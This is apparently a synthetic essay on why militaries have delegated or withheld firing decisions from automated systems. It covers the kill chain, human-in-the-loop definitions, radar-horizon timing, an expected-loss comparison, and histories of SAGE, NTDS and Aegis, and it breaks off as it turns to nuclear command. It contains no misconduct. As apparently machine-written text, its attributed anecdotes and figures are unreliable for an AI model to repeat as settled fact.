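# Why militaries have handed decisions to automated systems, and why they have refused

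## What it means to hand a military decision to a machine

Since the 1950s, armed forces have operated machines that can find a target, propose a shot or fire without further human action. Most of them defend something, such as a ship or an airfield. The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radars to its missiles, and the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile can both shoot down an aircraft without anyone approving that particular shot. Some commanders left this ability switched on, some forbade it, and some allowed it until an accident changed their minds. Their reasons matter now because the same institutions must decide how far to rely on AI that can do much more than track missiles.

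A decision to fire comes at the end of a series of smaller judgements, and a military can automate some of them and leave others to people. The phrase "letting the machine decide" is therefore too coarse to be much help.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence of detecting an object, tracking it, identifying it, deciding whether to fire at it, and firing. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) follows this sequence through the Ship Self-Defense System, the software that connects sensors and weapons on US warships without Aegis. The paper opens with a fictional account of night combat in the Gulf, which is a good example.

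Three amphibious ships are cruising off a hostile coast, close to busy airliner routes. In the first step, detection, their radars pick up echoes. A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a moving point with a position, course and speed. It also merges measurements from several sensors into one composite track. Sailors once did this plotting by hand. Every later step depends on the track being right, though plotting it does not seem to be a life-and-death decision.

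The next step is identification, in which an operator or a computer labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists the evidence that Aegis and Patriot use: the object's position, its speed, the electronic signals it emits, and its response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft send a coded reply. On both systems, either an operator or the computer can assign the label from this evidence. In Whitely's story, one aircraft leaves the airliner traffic and its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". When missiles separate from it, the label becomes "positive hostile".

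At this point, a person can add information the radar cannot supply, such as an intelligence report or a flight timetable. The person also has to apply the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when and against whom force may be used. The next step is the choice to shoot or wait. Software can prepare that choice almost completely by ranking the threats, matching each to a weapon and calculating when the weapon can reach it. After launch, the missile steers itself or follows guidance from the ship. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight.

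A machine can stand in for a person at any step, so the US Department of Defense has had to draw a line somewhere. In *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons, it drew the line at selecting the target. After someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft does not. A semi-autonomous weapon may still acquire, track and identify targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

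Identification is on that list of permitted functions, which is a little surprising because an officer who selects a target from a screen of labelled tracks is relying on labels that the computer may have assigned. If an airliner is mislabelled, the officer still makes the choice, but without the facts needed to make it well.

### Who has to act before the weapon fires

In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target but does not fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. The two modes may use all the same sensors and tracking software, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is confused, distracted or dead, the system fires only in automatic mode.

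Specialists describe the same contrast in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must act before the weapon fires. A person on the loop watches a weapon that fires without further human action, and can intervene. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air-defence systems, insists that these are different jobs and that training for one does not prepare anybody for the other. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI-policy group, adds a third category, taken from the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. Under their definition, a person is out of the loop when he or she cannot observe and correct the system in time, so a faster target can put an operator out of the loop even if nobody has changed the weapon's controls.

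The US Department of Defense requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Before the department reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. People often assume that American policy does require one. In April 2021 the four-star general in charge of Army Futures Command used the phrase to describe his own position, which he thought was well within policy.

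The terms may change again, since in mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's response, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, shows how loosely the categories fit real equipment. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop. The number of weapons that could fire without human help is therefore a poor measure of how much authority anyone has given up.

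A system's mode switch does not fully show who controls a decision. A person can have nominal control, the formal right to decide, without having practical control, which belongs to whoever's judgement settles the outcome. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who said that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Such a crew still presses the button, but does so whenever the computer recommends it.

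Practical control is hard to measure. An operator who approves 99 out of 100 recommendations may be checking each one and finding it sound, or may not be looking at all. Only cases where the machine was wrong and the operator could have known it show whether the operator was checking. Such cases are rare, and in war many are discovered only because someone died.

### Three ways of giving authority up

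The most visible way to hand over a decision is to switch a system's mode while it is operating. In Whitely's story, the officers first engage their attackers semi-automatically, then switch to full automatic for the last kills. Whoever makes the switch can see the situation at that moment and can, in principle, switch back. How much control they give up depends on the system's design. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the computer's logic once it was running.

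Officers can also delegate authority in advance by setting rules that the machine applies later. The officers in the story had entered their self-defence settings earlier that evening, before any target appeared. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, written in 1993 for a laboratory that helped design such systems, Ousborne recommended that operators use "preestablished doctrine" to fit the system to the threat rather than try to react in real time. Prengaman and colleagues describe a NATO study that proposed a short-range ship missile working under automated rules of engagement. On Aegis, separate rules can cover the IFF query, the identification, the removal of false tracks and the firing, so a captain can delegate some of these steps and keep control of the rest.

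A person who writes such a rule makes a real decision, perhaps a more considered one than anybody could make under attack, but it is about a class of cases. Someone who writes a rule to fire on anything low, fast and inbound has never seen the object that will one day meet it. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they could not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations, which are the ones a rule's writer is least likely to have imagined. With older systems, an engineer could at least read the rule afterwards and find out why the system fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation stress that this no longer holds for machine-learning systems. The decision rules in these systems come from training data, so operators may be delegating to a rule that nobody wrote down.

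The third way is through habit, without anyone ordering it. An operator sees a run of good recommendations, checks the next one a little less closely, and in time approves whatever appears. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants "automation bias." Kahn and colleagues divide its effects into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. As a civilian example of how the bias begins, they cite Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot himself and reported growing so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

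The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. Both terms describe how a person's trust compares with the system's accuracy, rather than a fixed temperament. Refusing to follow the computer is prudent if the system is bad, so someone who does not know how good the system is cannot tell whether a refusal is prudence or algorithm aversion. Experiments with soldiers have tried to measure both tendencies.

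Historians can trace two of the three routes, mode changes and written rules, through manuals, orders and computer logs. Habit leaves almost no record until investigators ask the crew what they were thinking.

### How much time there is

The usual argument for automatic fire is that people are too slow. That depends on the target, and the calculation for a sea-skimming missile is short enough to include here.

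Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. RF Essentials, an engineering reference, gives the distance at which it comes into view as

R = √(2 k Rₑ h₁) + √(2 k Rₑ h₂)

where Rₑ is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), h₁ the height of the radar, h₂ the height of the missile, and k a factor of 4/3 that allows for the slight downward bending of the beam in a standard atmosphere. For a radar 30 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the two terms are 22.6 km and 9.2 km, which makes 31.8 km.

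According to a US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, subsonic anti-ship missiles fly at Mach 0.9 and supersonic ones at Mach 2 or more. If sound travels at 343 metres a second, a missile flying straight at the ship arrives 103 seconds after crossing the horizon at Mach 0.9, or 46 seconds after at Mach 2.

The crew cannot use all of that time to decide. Their own missile needs time to fly out, and it must intercept the attacker far enough away that the debris does not hit the ship. Suppose, for illustration, that the interception must happen at least 5 km from the ship, that the defending missile averages Mach 2, and that the crew wants time for a second shot, fired the instant they see the first one miss. These assumptions give the following latest launch times, counted from first detection.

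| Attacking missile | Hits the ship at | Latest launch, one shot only | Latest first launch that allows a second shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.9 | 103 s | 80 s | 69 s |
| Mach 2 | 46 s | 32 s | 17 s |

These figures favor the defender. They assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, but Ousborne expects clutter near land and small radar reflections to shorten the detection range. The factor of 4/3 is also an average. Rottier and colleagues (2001) warn that refraction near coasts varies from place to place and hour to hour, which critically affects reaction time against fast sea-skimmers. Hesitation also lets the missile get closer. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, calculate that a missile at Mach 1 travels 3.43 km during a ten-second reaction time. At Mach 2 it travels 6.86 km, more than a fifth of the distance from the horizon.

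Seventeen seconds could be enough for one alert officer to make a decision about one supersonic missile, if the tracking and identification were already done. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and go on gaining understanding up to about seven. They want Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. That would fit within the seventeen seconds, though the numbers are uncertain because one of the two studies they cite for the threshold is a laboratory experiment on car drivers.

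Having an officer spend five seconds authorising fire against each missile fails when several arrive at once. Four simultaneous missiles take twenty seconds, and the last authorisation comes too late for a second shot. Ousborne reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles able to arrive together. Speed and numbers therefore have to be considered together, and the proposed five-second law reflects this by exempting time-critical defensive systems.

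The argument also doesn't apply to every target. The same radar can detect an object at an altitude of 100 m from 63.8 km away, which gives 207 seconds of warning at Mach 0.9, and it can detect an aircraft at ordinary cruising height from much further away. A planner choosing buildings to strike tomorrow has hours. The radar horizon therefore doesn't explain why a military would automate the choice in cases like these.

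### When automatic fire costs less

Time matters because it changes how often people make mistakes. A crew can make two kinds: failing to shoot at a real attacker, or shooting at something harmless. Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a general test for choosing between a person and a machine, based on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, how good or bad each outcome would be, and the prior probability that there is anything to respond to. The following is a simplified version for air defence, with illustrative numbers not taken from any real weapon.

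Let p be the chance that a track is hostile. Let m be the share of hostile tracks that go unengaged and f the share of harmless tracks that draw fire. L is the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false shot. The expected loss per track is p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × F, for a human crew and for an automatic system alike. Subtract one from the other, and automatic fire is better when

p × (m human − m machine) × L > (1 − p) × (f machine − f human) × F

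In a hypothetical attack on a ship, half the tracks are hostile. The crew, short of time, misses 60 per cent of the hostile tracks, while the machine misses 10 per cent. The crew wrongly fires on 1 per cent of harmless tracks and the machine on 5 per cent. For every 100 tracks, the machine therefore misses 25 fewer hostile ones (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) and fires on 2 more harmless ones (0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02). If the two losses count equally, automatic fire is much better, even though its rate of false shots is five times the crew's.

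If the same ship, crew and machine move to a quiet strait where one track in a hundred is hostile, the left side falls to 0.005 and the right side rises to about 0.04, so the crew should keep the decision. With these error rates, the two sides are equal when about 7 per cent of tracks are hostile. Even when half the tracks are hostile, the crew should keep the decision if a false shot is more than 12.5 times as bad as a miss, which a government might well believe of an airliner full of passengers. A commander who permits automatic fire in war but forbids it in peacetime may therefore be applying the same rule in both cases.

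The inequality is more useful for sorting arguments than for settling them. Its inputs are mostly unknown, since combat engagements are few and nobody can be sure what share of tracks will be hostile. It treats errors as independent, though a fault in shared software can produce the same false shot on every ship that carries it. It also compares a crew acting alone with a machine acting alone, but the crew can usually see the machine's recommendation, and its error rate may then resemble neither. Finally, it adds L and F as if one person bore both, although officers know that a captain whose ship sinks faces a different inquiry from one who destroys a friendly aircraft.

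### Explanations to test against the record

The inequality covers several of the reasons people give for delegation. Speed, numbers and lost communications all raise the human miss rate, and rivalry can make a miss look more damaging. Fear of error is a belief about the machine's false shots. The inequality does not cover manpower, professional pride or the politics of command, and if these matter, militaries have not simply been minimising losses. We would expect different evidence under each explanation.

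| Explanation | The claim | What the record should show if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| **For handing over** | | |
| Speed | People cannot finish the sequence in time | Automatic fire against missiles, human decisions for slower targets |
| Numbers of targets | One officer can judge a few tracks, not forty | Delegation in large raids, withdrawn when they end |
| Manpower | Machines need fewer trained people | Adoption where staff are scarce, even with time to spare |
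| Loss of communications | Nobody can reach the weapon or the commander | Delegation where jamming or attack threatens the links |
| Distrust of subordinates | Juniors may refuse, panic or act alone | Leaders automate the step at which a junior could disobey |
| Rivalry | The enemy will automate first | Adoption that follows news of rival programmes and runs ahead of testing |
| **For refusing** | | |
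| Professional identity | Judgement in combat is the officer's trade | Resistance from those whose skill the machine replaces, lasting after good tests |
| Responsibility | Someone must answer for a wrongful death | Officers take the machine's advice but insist on a human signature |
| Fear of error | The machine will hit the wrong thing | Resistance that fades with reliability and returns after accidents |
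| Loss of command authority | Seniors cannot steer what the machine does | Senior officers restrict automatic modes that crews would like to use |

The explanations overlap in practice, and how often a motive appears in the documents is a poor measure of its strength. Speed is a respectable reason to give in a requirements paper, but few officers would write that they distrust their lieutenants, or that they dislike a computer because it does their job.

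## Histories of how air-defence computers were adopted

Three times in about thirty years, American officers had to decide how much judgement to leave to air-defence computers. In the 1950s the Air Force built SAGE, a network for defending North America against bombers. The Navy took the Naval Tactical Data System, or NTDS, to sea for trials in 1961. Aegis, which absorbed NTDS, entered service in 1983.

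Most of what follows about the two naval systems comes from David Boslaugh, a retired Navy captain who worked on NTDS as an assistant project officer and later published its history in chapters on ETHW, the Engineering and Technology History Wiki. He is a good source on the order of events, because he cites contracts, test reports and official plans, and on the motives of the other builders, because he corresponded with them at length. He received few letters from their opponents, who appear mainly as the builders remembered them thirty years later. The website also carries a notice that someone has submitted a response to some of Boslaugh's claims in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*.

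### SAGE and what the Navy took from it

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was semi-automatic in that it divided the work between computers and people. Radars sent their reports to very large computers on land, which turned the echoes into tracks and displayed them to operators. The operators identified each aircraft and chose what to send against it. The computer then calculated the course an interceptor had to fly, and could transmit it to the autopilot of a suitably equipped fighter.

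The Navy encountered these ideas through Project Lamplight, a 1954 study of continental air defence directed by the managers of SAGE at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The study was partly meant to consider how to extend SAGE to ships. According to Boslaugh, the Navy's project officer, Commander Irvin McNally, sat through months of briefings that hardly mentioned the sea, complained to the study's director, and wrote a 15-page proposal himself. The Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat* also traces the naval project to Lincoln Laboratory's work on SAGE.

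McNally had toured SAGE sites and did not want to copy them, because computers that large would need their own command ship. An enemy would attack that ship first, and its loss would leave the whole task force blind. McNally proposed instead to put a smaller, transistorized computer on every large warship and let the ships share their tracks by radio. This design also affected rank, because any ship with the equipment could act as "net control", the station that ran the radio network. Some senior officers equated this with commanding the task force, and were angry that the captain of a mere frigate might do it.

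The Navy also planned to steer its fighter pilots from the ship, much as SAGE steered interceptors from the ground. ETHW's *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, another of Boslaugh's chapters, describes how a controller picked the interceptor and the computer worked out its speed, heading and altitude. The controller could read these orders to the pilot over the radio or send them by data link. A pilot receiving them by link could follow them on a cockpit display or let the link fly the aircraft through the autopilot. In either case, the aircrew took over for the attack once they could see the target by eye or on their own radar.

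### The failure of manual plotting

NTDS replaced a method that had worked in the Second World War. Sailors read positions off radar screens, plotted them by hand and calculated each aircraft's course and speed from successive points. Other sailors stood behind a transparent screen and wrote the results on it backwards in grease pencil so the officers on the other side could read them. Each ship tracked the aircraft in its own section of the sky and reported them to the others by voice radio.

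Boslaugh's *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO* describes two exercises in which jets overwhelmed this method. In 1948 the Royal Navy found that its teams could handle about 12 raids at once, a raid being one aircraft or several flying together. Above 20 raids the organisation broke down, regardless of how many men worked together or how experienced they were. In 1950 the US Navy ran a similar exercise and compared the planned attacks with what its ships had recorded. The ships had no record of a quarter of the attackers, and officers assigned a gun or an interceptor to only about 75 per cent of the rest.

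The defenders therefore assigned a weapon to about 56 per cent of attackers (0.75 × 0.75). The other 44 per cent would have reached the fleet even if every weapon had hit, so the human miss rate in the inequality given earlier was at least 0.44. Boslaugh takes the two 0.75 figures from a 1991 book about Aegis cruisers rather than from the exercise reports, so they are better read as approximate.

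According to an Australian account that Boslaugh quotes, an experienced operator could call out about twelve contacts a minute. An operator following twelve aircraft could therefore update each position once a minute, in which time an aircraft at 500 knots flies about 15 km. With twenty-four aircraft, each would fly about 30 km between updates. Extra operators helped up to a point, but all their reports had to go through the same voice circuits and onto the same board.

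Boslaugh blames the speed of jets, but the British result suggests that the number of raids mattered at least as much, since the same teams coped with twelve raids by the same kind of aircraft and failed with more than twenty. Speed reduced the number of raids they could handle. Neither exercise, as Boslaugh reports it, measured the opposite mistake of shooting at something harmless.

The Navy kept the results secret to hide them from the Soviet Union, so many of its own senior officers did not know about them either. Officers who later rejected the computer may therefore have believed that the manual method still worked.

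### What the program decided

Early NTDS automated only some steps of the engagement. An operator still had to find each echo on the screen and mark it for the computer with a track ball, because the designers judged automatic radar detection too immature. The computer ranked the threats and proposed the weapon, even though those tasks look much more like an officer's work.

The part of the program that did this was called threat evaluation and weapon assignment. ETHW's chapter on building the system sets out its steps:

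1. For each hostile or unidentified track, the program calculated how close the aircraft would come to the ship or area under defence, and when.
2. It adjusted the threat for speed, altitude, the size of the raid, the weapons carried if anyone knew them, and whether the track was confirmed hostile or merely unidentified.
3. It put the tracks in order and showed the most threatening to the ship's weapons coordinator, the officer who matched weapons to targets.
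4. It then checked every ship and interceptor in the force to see which had a weapon that could reach the attacker before the attacker released its own, and recommended one.
5. The coordinator accepted the recommendation, asked for trial calculations with other weapons, or added more weapons. A line then appeared on the displays of every linked ship to show who was engaging what.

McNally and his fellow designer Edward Svendsen, an engineer who had built codebreaking computers for the Navy, intended the system to aid judgement but not to pull the firing key. This made NTDS semi-automatic in the sense used here. The coordinator formally kept all his authority, but it is harder to say how much control he had in practice. With 20 raids inbound, he could not redo the ranking in his head. He could overrule the computer about a particular aircraft he had reason to worry about, but he could hardly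 check the whole list.

The ranking also contained other people's opinions about tactics. The project officers knew that this part of the program would intrude on the work of ship commanders, so they asked operational commands and other organisations to nominate experts for a committee. The committee wrote down the existing rules of anti-air warfare, then added new ones that exploited the computer's speed and memory. Two Navy officers chaired it, and the other 11 members were civilians. According to Boslaugh, the members had the confidence of the commands that sponsored them, but a captain would have been right to suspect that the program relied on somebody else's judgement.

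### The captains who said no

In 1962 some of the officers chosen to command the Navy's new guided-missile frigates learned that their ships would carry the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS). A few came to the project office to announce, in Boslaugh's words, that "no damned computer was going to tell them what to do". They said that it would certainly not fire their nuclear-tipped missiles, and that they would go to sea with it switched off.

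The project officers replied that the computer was there to advise and would never fire a weapon on its own. They did not mention that a captain who refused to use it would probably lose his command at once and might face a court martial.

The captains had combined two separate complaints. The project officers could answer the fear about nuclear missiles by describing the design, because the computer was not designed to do what the captains feared. Describing the design could not answer the complaint about being told what to do, because the system was designed to give advice.

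While the system was in development, the staff of Rear Admiral William Irvin, its sponsor in Washington, informally asked line officers (those eligible to command ships) for their views and found about 19 out of 20 opposed, some of them emotionally. Boslaugh does not give the number of officers asked or the wording of the question. In a later chapter, Boslaugh gives the figure as 95 per cent of *senior* officers and describes them as "adamantly" opposed, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. Most line officers seem to have disliked the idea, but it is less clear how strongly.

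Boslaugh points out that the same officer corps that resisted NTDS had taken to radar almost immediately, even though a radar's transmissions reveal the ship's position to an enemy. Earlier guided-missile ships already had analog computers that tracked a handful of targets and recommended when to fire. Radar gave officers more information to judge with, whereas NTDS also offered the judgement itself. Their resistance therefore fits concerns about professional identity and loss of command authority better than a simple dislike of machines.

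Some of the visible objections were practical and reasonable given what people knew then, and unlike the captains' objection, they could be tested. Electronics specialists told the Pacific Fleet's staff that a system with so many parts could not run for more than a few minutes without breaking down. Others expected that ships with NTDS would be unable to work with ships that lacked it, or that the combat information centre, the room from which officers ran the battle, would be useless when the computer stopped. Critics also said that sailors would never learn to maintain the system.

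Lieutenant Commander Chandler Swallow, who ran the operational trials of the Naval Tactical Data System at sea, invited visiting senior officers to sit at the consoles and work the threat-evaluation program. Boslaugh recounts in *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* that they were usually uneasy and said they would be giving up their judgement to a machine. Swallow had to keep reminding them that the computer's answers were recommendations rather than orders. He eventually concluded that the speed of the answers bothered them. The recommendation was on the screen by the time they had lifted a finger from the button, and he thought they would have been happier if the computer had appeared to think for a while. This is only Swallow's interpretation, but it is plausible, because an officer who gets an answer before he has begun to form his own has nothing to compare it with.

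### What changed, and in what order

The builders attributed the change of heart to familiarity. McNally and Svendsen had noticed that line officers usually became supporters once they understood what the system did and what it left alone. They chose to assemble the system at a laboratory in San Diego partly because the city had many experienced naval officers, and at the peak 77 line officers were working there on integration and testing. These officers learned the system and also changed it, since their experience at sea went into the program. But the builders wanted this explanation to be true, and officers sent to the project for months may also have supported it because they came to see their careers as tied to it.

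Fear of going without NTDS also persuaded officers at least once. In May 1961 Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh of the project office flew to Hawaii to brief the Pacific Fleet's doubtful senior staff. After he went through their worries about reliability one by one, a staff officer asked whether he had any concerns of his own. According to Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS*, Stoutenburgh said his main concern was that the fleet's large ships stood no chance against a massed Soviet air attack, and asked whether the staff meant to keep them tied to the pier until NTDS arrived. He expected anger, but one of the officers quietly asked when the large ships would get the system.

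The sea trials ran from October 1961 to April 1962 on the carrier *Oriskany* and the frigates *King* and *Mahan*. American aircraft simulated attacks, at first a few at a time and eventually in as many as 20 groups from many directions, about the number that had overwhelmed the British plotting teams. Swallow reported that when NTDS worked, it was an order of magnitude faster and more accurate than manual plotting, and no attack overwhelmed it.

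The system's programs failed at least once a day, and on some days three or four times. One wrong instruction in a seldom-used part of *Oriskany*'s program reset a clock and stopped all three of the ship's computers, in a few cases during the heaviest attacks. For a time, small errors in the ships' estimates of their own positions produced up to three separate tracks for a single aircraft, until programmers wrote a routine to align them. The hardware was far more reliable than expected, with computers averaging 1,500 hours between failures against a goal of 200. Rear Admiral Charles Bergen, who had just taken over the Navy's test organisation, wrote that he would have had to reject the system if the equipment had performed as badly as the programs.

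The trials were not fully independent. Irvin, who had sponsored NTDS in Washington, took command of the test organisation in 1960 and had Swallow, another veteran of the sponsor's office, assigned to run the evaluation. Boslaugh concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but takes it as a sign of how much senior leaders wanted the system to succeed. The failures he records make it unlikely that the testers hid much. What they chose to count is a bigger problem. They scored aircraft detected and tracked, simulated missile launches and gun engagements, and interceptors guided into firing position. Boslaugh's list includes no count of friendly or harmless aircraft that officers would have engaged by mistake. The Navy could therefore measure how far the computer reduced misses, but learn little about whether it made mistaken engagements more likely.

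The dates also make it unlikely that the trials led to the decision to adopt. The Navy authorised detailed design of production equipment in December 1961, two months after the trials began. In March 1962, before they had ended, it ordered planning to equip 17 ships. Full approval came only in March 1963. By then the eleven frigates among those 17 ships were to receive NTDS whether or not their captains wanted it.

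Support from the top settled the matter. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's senior officer from 1955 to 1961, liked McNally's proposal and pushed for it throughout. John Connally, Secretary of the Navy in 1961, had directed fighters from a ship during the war and had seen a mass kamikaze attack nearly overwhelm the plotters. The two men wanted the system in five years, when such a project would normally take about thirteen. Boslaugh sets the anecdote of the captains in 1962 but writes as though Burke were still in office, so it probably compresses events. He mentions no delay caused by the captains' refusal, and he does not say whether any of them left the system off at sea.

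Projects without such a patron fared worse. In 1967 the office of the Chief of Naval Operations backed Seahawk, a plan to link all the computers on a ship into a single system. ETHW's *Legacy of NTDS*, the last of Boslaugh's chapters, says it came to nothing, probably because its sponsor was weaker and the managers of the separate systems did not want to answer to an overall manager. Canada's DATAR, an earlier system for plotting ships, submarines and aircraft around a convoy, had worked to its navy's satisfaction in trials on Lake Ontario in 1953. The Canadians had an unusual motive for automating. Their navy had provided almost half the escorts in the Battle of the Atlantic, but its officers had seldom commanded a convoy, and they hoped that better equipment would put them in charge.

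DATAR ended for lack of money. The American builders' draft history says a fire had destroyed one of the test systems, but the historian John Vardalas found no record of it. If it is unclear what happened to a working system, it is probably even harder to find out why officers rejected others. People write memoirs about the projects that succeeded, so readers of those memoirs will tend to conclude that officers get over their resistance.

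### Moving the firing key

On the first NTDS ships, the computer passed important targets to an older set of equipment, the weapons direction system. An officer called the engagement controller, who sat at one of that system's consoles, loaded and fired the missiles. The designers had kept the two systems separate because nobody yet knew whether NTDS would work.

By early 1960 the project officers thought the separation was wasteful. Stoutenburgh and Lieutenant Commander Joseph Randolph worked out how NTDS could do the older equipment's job, and in May Stoutenburgh presented the plan to the board that decided what went aboard new ships. On a frigate, two NTDS consoles, a control panel and a signal converter would replace five consoles, six refrigerator-sized cabinets and another converter. The change would save 300 cubic feet of space and 7,000 pounds high up in the ship, where weight is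 most troublesome. The ship would also need two fewer men at battle stations and could pass a target to the missiles a few seconds faster. The board agreed, provided the new program fitted into the existing computers.

The Navy approved the transfer of the firing key about two years before the frigate captains came to say that no computer would fire their missiles. The project officers' assurance to them was accurate, because the engagement controller still had to press the key, although he did so at an NTDS console. But the key was now on the same equipment as the recommendation, and the arguments for moving it there were mostly about weight, space and staffing. Nobody involved seems to have thought they were deciding whether machines should kill, so a historian who looked only for debates on that question would miss this decision.

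The opposition came from the Bureau of Naval Weapons, which had always owned this equipment and resented losing it to the Bureau of Ships. Some of its officers demanded that Randolph promise in writing to resign his commission if he failed, and he sent the letter. Boslaugh also repeats what he calls a legend, that one long-serving engineer at the weapons bureau applied for retirement on hearing where the key was going. These people were defending a function and a budget against another office rather than opposing the computer. Readers of memoirs can easily mistake such disputes for principled resistance to automation, and the disputes may have slowed it just as much.

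The new arrangement first went to sea in the frigate *Wainwright*, which the Navy commissioned in January 1966. Over three months that summer, her crew destroyed six targets with missiles fired through NTDS. Her captain, Robert Foreman, had run the Navy's project for the missile she carried. When the program turned out too big for the ship's two computers, he ranked every function from essential to unnecessary and asked the programmers to cut the least necessary ones first. Foreman was deciding what the system included four years after other captains had promised to leave it off, though he was not a typical convert.

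### Aegis and the captain's rules

Aegis began as a missile project in the 1960s, after an over-ambitious predecessor called Typhon failed. It moved slowly until October 1967, when Soviet-built missiles fired from Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. American officers now had proof that small boats could sink a warship with guided missiles, and they wanted a defence that could react very quickly.

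Many officers still doubted Aegis, mostly on engineering grounds. Senior officers had seen an earlier generation of the same type of radar perform badly on two ships. Wayne Meyer, who ran a rival missile project, told Boslaugh in 1966 that Aegis would be a colossal waste of time. In 1970 the Navy put Meyer in charge of it. He judged every proposed change against five measures, including reaction time, and stayed until the first Aegis ship, *Ticonderoga*, was in service.

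In Boslaugh's account, two Navy offices were arguing by the 1970s about which program should process a target first, with no mention of how long an officer would need. NTDS ran every target through threat evaluation before assigning a weapon. The Aegis office wanted to send low, fast missiles straight to the fire-control computer because they might hit the ship seconds after the radar first detected them. The NTDS office replied that threat evaluation took only milliseconds. A few milliseconds would not have saved a ship, so speed alone cannot explain the dispute, and Boslaugh adds that the two offices were also competing for control of the same radar. The Navy ended the dispute by making NTDS part of Aegis.

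The Navy calls the separate rules that an Aegis captain can switch on "doctrine," a word that elsewhere means the general principles by which a force fights. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes in general terms how someone enters doctrine into the combat system by hand to select and adjust its automatic reactions to threats. Kahn and colleagues list the settings on Aegis, which range from almost no delegation to nearly complete delegation.

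| Setting | What the computer does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track and the evidence about it | Label the track and make all later decisions |
| IFF doctrine | Sends the coded radio query to any aircraft inside a chosen area | Interpret the reply |
| Identification doctrine | Labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile | Check the label and decide whether to fire |
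| Drop-track doctrine | Removes tracks that meet preset criteria for being false, such as echoes from weather | Set the criteria |
| Auto SM (for Standard Missile) | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Order the engagement |
| Auto-Special | Engages and fires at whatever meets preset conditions | Set the conditions, watch, and halt the engagement if necessary |

Suppose a captain expects an attack with sea-skimming missiles from the north. Before nightfall he has the crew enter a rule covering anything that approaches from that side, very low and faster than any airliner, and activates Auto-Special for those conditions alone. Firing at anything else still needs an officer's order. If such a missile appears at three in the morning, the ship fires at it automatically while he sleeps. He is on the loop at best, but he chose the conditions when he had time to think, and he could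 have left Auto-Special off.

This answers the 1962 complaint better than the project officers' promise that the computer would only advise. A captain who writes the rule is telling the computer what to do, much as he leaves standing orders for the officer of the watch. That may be one reason Aegis captains could accept a weapon that could fire by itself. This is an inference, since Boslaugh does not connect doctrine with the earlier resistance, and Kahn and colleagues do not quote any captain who did. Simpler explanations are that a new generation of officers had grown up with NTDS, that missiles had become more frightening, and that nobody had to use Auto-Special.

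The Navy still had people do much of the work. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. They also quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns crews not to trust the IFF equipment because it may be faulty. If an aircraft fails to reply, the crew should send as many friendly aircraft as possible to the contact. If time is short and the aircraft has not replied correctly, they must assume it is an enemy. A sailor who follows that instruction still takes part in the decision, but applies a preset rule much as the computer would.

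## Testimony and documents on nuclear warning and retaliation

The designers of a nuclear command system have to guard against two failures. An enemy could kill the country's leaders in a surprise attack, leaving nobody to order retaliation, or the leaders could order retaliation for an attack that is not happening. In terms of the inequality given earlier, a miss and a false shot would both be catastrophic, and the chance that any particular alarm is real is tiny.

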